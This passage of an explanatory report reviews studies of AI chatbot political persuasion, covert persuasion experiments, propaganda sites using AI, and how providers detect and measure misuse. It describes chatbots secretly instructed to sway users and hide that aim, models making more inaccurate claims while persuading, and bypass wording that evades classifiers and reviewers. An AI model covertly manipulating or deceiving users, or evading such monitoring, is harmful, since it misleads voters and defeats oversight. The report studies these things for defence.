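The 2026 experiments can't show whether the information prompt made their models more or less persuasive, because every model that argued about policy received it and none received the plain prompt. If the information prompt also weakened GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, the AI's measured lead over people is slightly too small. The prompt appears useful on average for the models and issues in the 2025 study, but anyone assessing a newer model has to test its effect again.

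### Persuasion at the cost of accuracy

A model that has to keep producing claims eventually has few good ones left. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, a lenient standard that 81% met.

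The methods that increased persuasion mostly lowered the share of claims that were accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with the information prompt, against 78% with other prompts. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, they estimated that the combination shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at first. It made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate, while the average condition made 5.6, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

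The falsehoods may be a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims persuade. Stronger evidence comes from a statistical comparison across all conditions, in which the researchers found that inaccurate claims added no persuasive benefit after accounting for the total number of claims.

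In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their conversation partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). A propagandist with a weak case therefore loses little by letting the model invent support for it, at least within a single conversation where nobody checks the claims.

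Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stay factual, but in every country the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when supporting right-leaning candidates than when supporting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point this out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two 2025 studies. Rand thinks the models reproduce a pattern in their training data.

### How long the effects last

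Three of the projects questioned participants again later to see whether the effect lasted. In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' American experiment.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 people, about two-thirds of those who had discussed policy, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

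These results suggest that the effect on opinion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of the effect survived each month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the researchers measured 14%. The comparison is rough because it combines different experiments and the 14% figure could be anywhere from 3% to 26%. A campaign that talked to voters in the last week before an election would keep much more of the effect than one that started in spring.

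### What the design leaves out

These experiments measure how persuasive a model is once it has someone's attention, which the researchers paid for. Participants had to stay for at least two turns, and most stayed much longer, but they had already agreed to spend the time. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would hold such conversations unpaid. Nobody argued the other side either, whereas in a real campaign an opponent, a newspaper or a relative might answer the model's claims the same day.

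Participants are also unusual in being willing to discuss politics with a stranger on a website. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues adjusted their results to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed. However, adjustments of this kind cannot correct for that willingness.

Participants could often tell that someone was trying to persuade them. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, they knew this in advance, according to *Nature*'s press release on the study. In the 2026 experiments, they did not know whether their partner was a machine, but anyone who rates a policy, hears one side of the argument and then rates it again can guess the purpose. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This does not easily explain an effect that is still measurable months later, but it could have somewhat inflated the immediate effect.

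An influence operation would hide its motive and its use of AI. The evidence suggests that hiding them would make a small difference at most to how persuasive it is. Waldron describes a related study in which an AI's arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs even among participants who thought it was a human expert. Concealment probably helps an operator more by getting people to reply at all.

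## Persuasion outside the experiment

In a real campaign, nobody pays voters to argue with a chatbot. A persuader has to reach people and get them to talk, and any change of opinion has to last until they vote. A simple model multiplies these steps:

*change in the population = share reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × part that lasts*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign advertises its chatbot to 300,000 of a million voters, and 2% of those who see the advertisement, or 6,000 people, talk to it. The conversation wins over 10% of them, or 600 people, and 40% of that effect lasts until election day. The campaign ends up with 240 more supporters, a gain of 0.024 percentage points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would double that gain, but so would an advertisement that got 4% of people to talk to the chatbot. The experiments in the previous section provide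 estimates only for the share of people won over and how much of the effect lasts.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of covert persuasion in everyday use. The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up for a chatbot app that the team had built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After giving people four weeks to get used to the app, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks in August and September 2026.

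For 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was already discussing a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into talk about money and work.

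| Measure of the shift towards the side argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion (95% interval) | One open conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions about UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The covert effect on the three questions is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point shift in support is not distinguishable from zero.

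### Why the gap was so large

Unpersuasive models can't explain the gap. In a paid survey experiment with 1,000 people before the launch, Velez and colleagues found that open conversations about UBI with the same two models moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. They also paid people to discuss social media and mental health with the app's assistant, which had a hidden instruction to present social media as beneficial. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. But that instruction let the assistant argue at length, so the trial doesn't rule out that the UBI instruction was too weak.

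A more convincing explanation is that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mention UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen, which brought the share to 60% by the end of the study. Even so, UBI came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations. Most political subjects would have given the assistant fewer chances, since immigration appeared in 0.3% of conversations on the app and abortion in 0.04%.

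The assistant also didn't always argue the side it was supposed to. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who got the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people it reached was

*0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07*.

Among people who got the argument, the effect is still only a fifth of that of an open conversation. The rest of the tenfold gap, roughly a factor of two, comes from people who never got it.

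Length probably explains part of that factor of five. The sentences naming UBI had a median total of 54 words in a covert conversation, against 212 in an open one. Fading may also contribute, because the final survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument could be weeks old. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. These people were not a random sample, so the figure is only suggestive. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. If it faded as GPT-4o's effect did in the 2025 British study, about 0.14 would be left after a month, and the gap would be closer to four to one.

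Repeated persuasion didn't clearly have a larger effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. The margin of error on this comparison is larger than the average effect, so repetition could still matter.

Users in the covert group rated the app as slightly more biased than the control group did, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and were less willing to keep using it, by 0.14 points on the same kind of scale. But they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so this reaction had not yet reduced their use of the app. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

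### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign without its own popular app has to pay for people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost by separating whether voters receive a message from whether they then accept it. They measured acceptance with a survey experiment on lower college tuition for illegal immigrants. Conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks.

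To estimate the cost of the first step, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, with and without a $1 payment. They also priced conversations on the survey site Prolific and video advertisements on YouTube. They then divided the cost of each contact by its assumed lasting effect to get the cost per persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
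|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement and $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The arithmetic is correct, but chatbots look cheaper than video only because of one assumption. Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would keep 1% of its survey effect in the real world, because people pay less attention to real advertisements, but that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. They had asked 12 experts to estimate the figure for video, and 1% was the lowest answer. At the median answer of 14%, persuading one voter by video costs about $7. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost per persuaded voter to between $341 and $526.

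Some difference in treatment is fair, since a person typing replies is more attentive than one waiting for an advertisement to end. But the researchers' transcripts suggest that people recruited through Meta engaged less than survey participants, so 100% is too high. Newer models don't change the ranking either. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, conversations about immigration were about one and a half times as persuasive as a video. If that advantage lasted, the chatbot's cost would fall by a third but remain far above $7.

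The Meta trial also measured engagement. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Multiplying that share by the chatbot's assumed 5-point effect gives 0.044 points across everyone who saw the advertisement. This is almost the same as the 0.05 assumed for the video, because low engagement offsets the chatbot's much larger effect. The researchers estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes.

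### What people think of AI outreach

Voters may also resent the attempt. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to contact people. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

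Using a chatbot lowered the acceptability of the outreach by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, and worsened views of the organisation behind it by 0.55 and 0.48 points on the same length of scale. Openly aiming to persuade had similar effects, and also made people feel much more strongly that the campaign threatened their freedom to decide. The combined effect of a chatbot and persuasion was no worse than the sum of their separate effects, and in Britain it was somewhat less negative than that sum on several measures.

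Yet the chatbot had no detectable effect on how willing people said they were to take part. Average willingness was close to the middle of the scale, which seems high compared with the 0.9% who wrote two messages in the Meta trial. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a description, and people who say they are fairly interested can still ignore a real invitation. The damage to the organisation's reputation should deter an honest campaign more than an influence operation, which hides both its use of AI and the organisation behind it.

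### Labels and warnings

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. The experiments suggest that such a label hardly weakens persuasion, despite how people judge AI outreach.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages written by GPT-4o about less polarised policies, such as salaries for college athletes. They told some readers that an AI had written the text and others that a human expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0).

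Earlier research had suggested the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field, describes studies in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-generated as less persuasive, or their source as less competent. But people can rate a message poorly and still be influenced by it, so measured changes of opinion are better evidence of persuasion.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its persuasive effect much more than just labelling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a campaign's chatbot. Support rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure, by 13.1 with a prominent AI label, and by only 6.3 when the label came with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade the user and conceal that goal. The label alone probably didn't reduce persuasion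 because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

An influence operation will not publish the instructions it gives its chatbot, so a warning that doesn't need the operator's cooperation would be more useful. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people before a conversation with a chatbot that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models' answers may be one-sided. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%) and did not detectably reduce general trust in AI. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so it may work less well for people who heard it weeks ago or see it every day.

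### Propaganda sites that adopted AI writing

Influence operations can avoid having to start conversations by publishing articles instead. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and then it began rewriting stories with an OpenAI model. The researchers could date the change because one article included a note naming the model, and others revealed instructions to favour Republicans or take a cynical tone about NATO.

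The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used a busy earlier period as the baseline, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. The site also drew on a wider range of sources, since AI could translate Russian reports and add a slant to mainstream ones. The researchers cannot rule out that other changes at the site contributed.

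To test persuasiveness, they randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 Americans. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible. AI therefore seems to have increased the number of articles without a clear loss of persuasiveness or credibility.

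The study did not measure readership, and publishing more articles does not necessarily attract more readers. Wack and colleagues think most of the rewritten news was there to make the site look genuine. The damage came from more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. In the model at the start of this section, the AI text may have helped with reach by making the site look real, even though it persuaded no better than the copied articles.

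A later campaign appears to have used models whose use a provider cannot monitor. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, analysed 2,646 French articles from a campaign known as Storm-1516 or CopyCop. Their tests support an earlier finding that the operators used Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family, and suggest that they also used models from the French company Mistral. The articles were vaguer, more subjective and more negative than mainstream French journalism, and they cited fewer sources. The comparison set contained no human-written propaganda, so these differences may arise because the articles are propaganda rather than because AI wrote them.

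### Close elections and control of the chatbot

Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. In a hypothetical state where a million voters use the same chatbot, a one-point shift among them would be 10,000 votes. Florida decided the 2000 US presidential election by 537 votes. But the true effect behind their one-point estimate could be zero, and the estimate concerns a policy on which few people have settled views. The researchers expect a smaller effect in a prominent election.

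The concern is more serious when the persuader controls the chatbot. A provider already has users who start the conversations themselves, so it avoids most of the cost of reaching people. It could also go further than the experiment did, for example by training the model to persuade or by favouring biased sources. The safeguards described earlier offer no protection against this, because the provider runs them.

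A provider whose chatbot promotes a political view too forcefully is likely to attract attention. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users would find a subtler slant harder to notice, but Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect it by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers over time. Such an audit would work best on a chatbot that favours the same side with everyone. The assistant in their experiment argued for UBI with opponents and against it with supporters, so an auditor would have needed accounts with known opinions to detect the pattern.

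## Measuring misuse in real conversations

Measuring how often people try to misuse a chatbot requires their real conversations, and for hosted models the provider holds nearly all of these. The provider can run a classifier over all its traffic, read a random sample, or oversample conversations that look risky and correct for the oversampling. Serious misuse is so rare that each method needs either an enormous sample or extremely accurate labels.

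### Sampling something rare

The simplest way to measure misuse is to read a random sample of conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 involves misuse, a sample of 100,000 will contain one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. To get within about 20% of the true rate, a provider needs roughly 100 cases, which means reading 10 million conversations.

Language models can read far more conversations than people can. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the system Anthropic uses to analyse its traffic, puts the cost of summarising and grouping 100,000 conversations at $48.81. At that price, 10 million would cost about $4,900, so money is no longer the main obstacle for a large company.

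A provider can also concentrate on conversations where misuse is more likely. Pinterest does this with posts on its social network, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain. Each day the company draws a sample in which widely viewed posts and posts with high automatic risk scores have a better chance of selection. A language model labels the sampled posts, and each one then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Applied to conversations, the estimate is

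*number of misuse cases = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ*,

where *yᵢ* is 1 if the reviewer judged conversation *i* to be misuse and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is the probability that the conversation entered the sample.

Suppose a provider has a million conversations, and a classifier gives 10,000 of them a high risk score. Reviewers read 1,000 of the high-risk conversations and find 50 cases of misuse. They also read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one case. Each case found in the high-risk group represents 10 cases, and the one found in the other group represents 990, so the estimate is 500 + 990 = 1,490 cases, or 0.15% of all conversations. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 51 cases in 2,000, or 2.6%, which is about 17 times too high.

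Such an estimate can be fragile. In this example, two-thirds of it comes from a single conversation, and if the reviewers had happened to miss that one, they would have estimated 500 cases. They still have to sample the low-risk group, because if they read only what the classifier had marked, they would learn nothing about the misuse it overlooks.

### Why most flags are wrong

Running a classifier over everything avoids sampling error, but false alarms then become a much bigger problem. Take 10 million conversations, of which 100 involve misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations will flag 90 of the 100 real cases and about 10,000 harmless conversations. The share of its flags that are correct is

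*90 / (90 + 10,000)* ≈ 0.9%.

If about 1 in 100,000 conversations involves misuse, a classifier that judges 99.9% of harmless conversations correctly will still wrongly flag about 100 of them for every conversation that involves misuse. More than 99% of its flags will be wrong, and a provider that reported its flag rate as the prevalence of misuse would overstate it about a hundredfold.

The correction for grader errors given earlier doesn't make the estimate reliable, because it requires knowing the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the provider thought that rate was 0.101% when it was really 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would come out below zero. Missed cases matter much less. Catching 80% of misuse instead of 90% would change the estimate by about a tenth, at most. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms.

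Providers deal with the false alarms by reviewing the flags a second time. A service with a billion conversations a week would produce about a million flags at these rates, and reading each for two minutes would occupy more than 800 full-time reviewers. It makes sense to have a slower, more capable model read them first. If that model keeps 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, the roughly 10,000 flags from the smaller example drop to 181, which is few enough for people to read, and 81 of those are real.

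The second model will probably do worse than that, because the conversations the first one wrongly flagged are unusually hard to classify. At Pinterest, most false alarms are borderline material. If the second model let through 10% of the false alarms, reviewers would get 1,081 conversations, including the same 81 real cases.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews conversations and accounts for violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. This context helps staff judge cases that a classifier gets wrong, such as fiction or history that involves violence. Staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. The company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

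Second-stage review can't recover misuse that the first classifier missed. In the example, the first classifier misses 10 cases among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, and the second model wrongly discards nine of the 90 cases that were flagged, so the provider would count 81 cases instead of 100. To find three of the 10 missed cases on average, the provider would have to label three million of the unflagged conversations with almost no mistakes.

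### How Clio groups conversations

A classifier finds only the kinds of misuse its developers anticipated. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns nobody had thought to look for, without having staff read huge numbers of private chats. Tamkin and colleagues describe how the company used Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections.

Claude first picked out conversations about US politics, voting or democratic participation. A model then wrote a short summary of each one, for example of the task the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out private details. Software turned each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorted the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats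 the last two steps.

A model then wrote a title and description for each cluster, based on examples from it. Clio arranged the clusters in a hierarchy, so that staff could start with a broad topic and narrow it to something as specific as one type of campaign text. When a cluster looked suspicious, authorised reviewers ran further analyses, read a limited number of conversations and removed accounts that had broken the rules.

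When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations and uses a model to remove any whose description reveals private information. For safety work, it skips both protections and lets staff trace clusters to individual accounts, because they couldn't otherwise ban anyone. *CLIOPATRA*, a 2026 study, examines whether an attacker could extract personal information from Clio's output.

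Clio's advantage is that it can reveal coordination between accounts. It found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated scheme, and Anthropic removed them. An influence operation run from many accounts would produce a similar pattern.

Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed in 2024 was ordinary campaign work, which its policy banned at the time. The company's rules are now narrower, so the same traffic would produce a lower rate of misuse.

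In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Real conversations wander more, so Clio may be less accurate on them. Tamkin and colleagues also had Claude score real conversations for how concerning they were and compared the results with Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across clusters of conversations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated Claude's scores as the truth, and their comparison could not reveal harmful content that both systems missed.

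Clio is poorly suited to measuring weapons misuse, where one conversation may matter more than a thousand others. A single extreme request is either hidden in a cluster of milder ones or forms no cluster.

### Bans, referrals and published prevalence

Most enforcement figures companies publish are counts. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub how many accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. Earlier versions of the page, from February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026, give the previous totals.

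| Period | Accounts Anthropic banned |
|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The nearly eightfold jump in 2026 could be due to more users, better detection or the removal of large batches of automatically created accounts, so it doesn't show that misuse grew eightfold. Anthropic's published totals don't separate bans for violence or political deception from bans for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported region. One person can also have many accounts banned.

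Appeals give a little information about mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024. The number of appeals was only about 3.5% of the number of bans, and people who appealed were presumably more likely than average to be innocent, so 11% is probably far too high as an error rate for all bans. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, which is probably too low an estimate because some people who lose an account by mistake open another instead of appealing.

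OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, along with government requests for user data, but no total for bans. In October the company disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no number of users or conversations. A change in OpenAI's standard for referrals could change the count even if users' behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to particular statistics.

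Published prevalence estimates are scarcer. One estimate for political misuse comes from Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations, which found election violations in 0.002% of them. Since that is only about five conversations, the analysis raised at most about five false alarms, or one in 50,000 conversations. That limit is 50 times lower than the false-alarm rate of the classifier in the example above. The result sets no such limit on the number of violations the analysis missed.

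OpenAI has estimated prevalence per user for another sensitive subject. *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis*, an article from the British engineering institution IET, reports that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This isn't misuse, but OpenAI could report violent planning in the same form. The estimate would be harder to make if violent planning is much rarer. At a prevalence of 0.15%, about 57% of the flags from the classifier in the example would be correct, instead of 0.9%.

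### What public chat logs can show

Outside researchers can't sample a company's traffic, so they use conversations that people have agreed to share. The best known collection is WildChat, which offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the chats. *WildChat* (2024) analysed toxic messages in the first million conversations and identified the seven most prominent bypass prompts. Many bypass prompts were exact copies of text circulating online. This is evidence that people reuse bypass prompts that others have found, but it doesn't show how common misuse is in general.

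A person planning an attack has good reason to avoid a chatbot whose logs are published, so WildChat may undercount this kind of misuse. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) also notes that WildChat isn't representative of ChatGPT users and that heavy users dominate it. Tamkin and colleagues found that LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, contained more conversations in which people deliberately tested a model's limits, which would instead inflate an estimate of ordinary misuse.

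The published files can also leave out harmful conversations. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals, notes that the public version of WildChat's 4.8-million-conversation release removes content flagged by moderation, while a restricted version keeps it. A count of harmful requests in the public version therefore mostly covers those the moderation filter missed.

Counting users is also hard. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) linked WildChat conversations through coded internet addresses, but several people can share an address and one person can use several. The paper also found huge spikes in the later data, so it used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the non-conversational activity.

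### Studying accounts instead of messages

For misuse that unfolds over weeks, the account is often a better unit of analysis than the message. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched the summary to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The median account had used Claude for 16 different techniques, a range that no one could have seen from a single message.

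They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the three parts rather than multiplying them, so an account could score highly even without an identified victim. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

These accounts are a sample only of the people Anthropic caught misusing Claude. The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, and the researchers chose these 832 because they had enough detail to classify them. Some investigations start with tips from outside partners, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, so which accounts the company catches depends partly on where those partners look.

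Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but it could explain all of it. Suppose low-risk users outnumbered riskier ones two to one throughout the year. If Anthropic became two and a half times as likely to catch the riskier users, and no more likely to catch the rest, the riskier users' share of the sample would rise from 33% to 56%. The researchers also saw more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered, which makes a real change more plausible, but a shift in detection could affect that measure too.

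### What providers can't see

Conversations with open-weight models on private computers never reach a provider. Some business customers have agreements under which a provider keeps little or none of their data. Anthropic, for example, excludes accounts with zero-retention agreements from Clio. A real-time classifier can still block these customers' requests, but the provider can't reanalyze the conversations later with a better classifier.

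Successful bypasses are also likely to be missing from the figures, because wording that leads a model to classify a request as harmless may have the same effect on a similar model reviewing the conversation. Harmless-looking requests that form part of a larger plan are even harder to detect when a user spreads them across different companies' models.

A provider can estimate some of the misuse it misses by comparing two detection methods. If one finds 60 cases, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the second method has found half of the first method's cases. Its 50 cases are then probably about half of all cases, which suggests a total of 100, of which 20 are on neither list. This assumes that cases missed by one method are no more likely than others to be missed by the other. Well-disguised misuse tends to escape both, so the true total is usually higher.

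New state laws will make some incidents visible to regulators. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January, requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's law will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 1, 2027. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

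These reports will cover only a small part of misuse. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack with five victims would normally fall below that threshold even if a chatbot helped plan it, and covert political persuasion falls outside the definition. Audits could reveal more if auditors examine how a company samples its traffic and reviews what it flags, but a company can't report misuse it never detected.

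## Reports of political influence operations that used chatbots

OpenAI has published reports on influence operations among its own users since 2024, and Anthropic since 2025. The companies know what the operators typed and can find some of the resulting posts, but they almost never learn whether a post changed anyone's mind.

### How investigators build a case

An investigation begins with a lead, often from the AI company's own monitoring but sometimes from outsiders. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a tip from Meta led OpenAI to investigate an account that was writing pro-Russian articles for African news sites. Investigators then read the account's requests, which can reveal who is behind it. Iranian users whom Anthropic banned had hidden their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but they repeatedly named their institutions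 in conversation with Claude.

Investigators search the internet for text that the model wrote. An exact match shows that the text was published, but not always how, because several people may handle it before it appears. Investigators combine these matches with other clues, such as the language of the prompts, the hours of activity and public records, to work out who is responsible. The country is usually easier to identify than the employer, and the paying client is harder still. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency through shared infrastructure that led back to a single account, but it couldn't identify the agency's clients.

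The company then bans the accounts, builds detection for similar behaviour, passes information to other firms or the authorities, and may publish a report. Anthropic points out that it can catch an operation while the operators are still writing the material, earlier than a social media company usually can. Once the posts are live, Anthropic depends on public sources and other companies' data.

### The Breakout Scale

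Investigators can count followers, views and likes, but these numbers are easy to misread. In a case that OpenAI reported in 2025, an X account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014 under a different name and had gone years without posting, so it was probably stolen, and its followers had probably never chosen to follow Focus Lens News.

Both companies therefore use a scale that measures how far content spreads beyond where the operators first posted it. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed six categories, and Nimmo has since investigated influence operations for OpenAI.

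| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond the original communities |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat the message |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

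Nimmo designed the scale to measure potential impact, so a high category doesn't mean that an operation changed anyone's mind. In 2016 a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, secretly arranged two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people to bring guns. Nimmo puts this in Category Six because it could have led to violence, but fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt.

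A higher category also doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. One tweet from a Russian network in OpenAI's February report had more than 150,000 views, and OpenAI rated that operation at the top of Category Three. It gave a higher rating, at the low end of Category Four, to a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. That campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news sites had published its articles.

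SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to measure influence is to compare behaviour with what it would have been without the operation. The persuasion experiments used control groups to make this comparison. A case report has no control group, so its rating is at best evidence that people had a chance to be influenced.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

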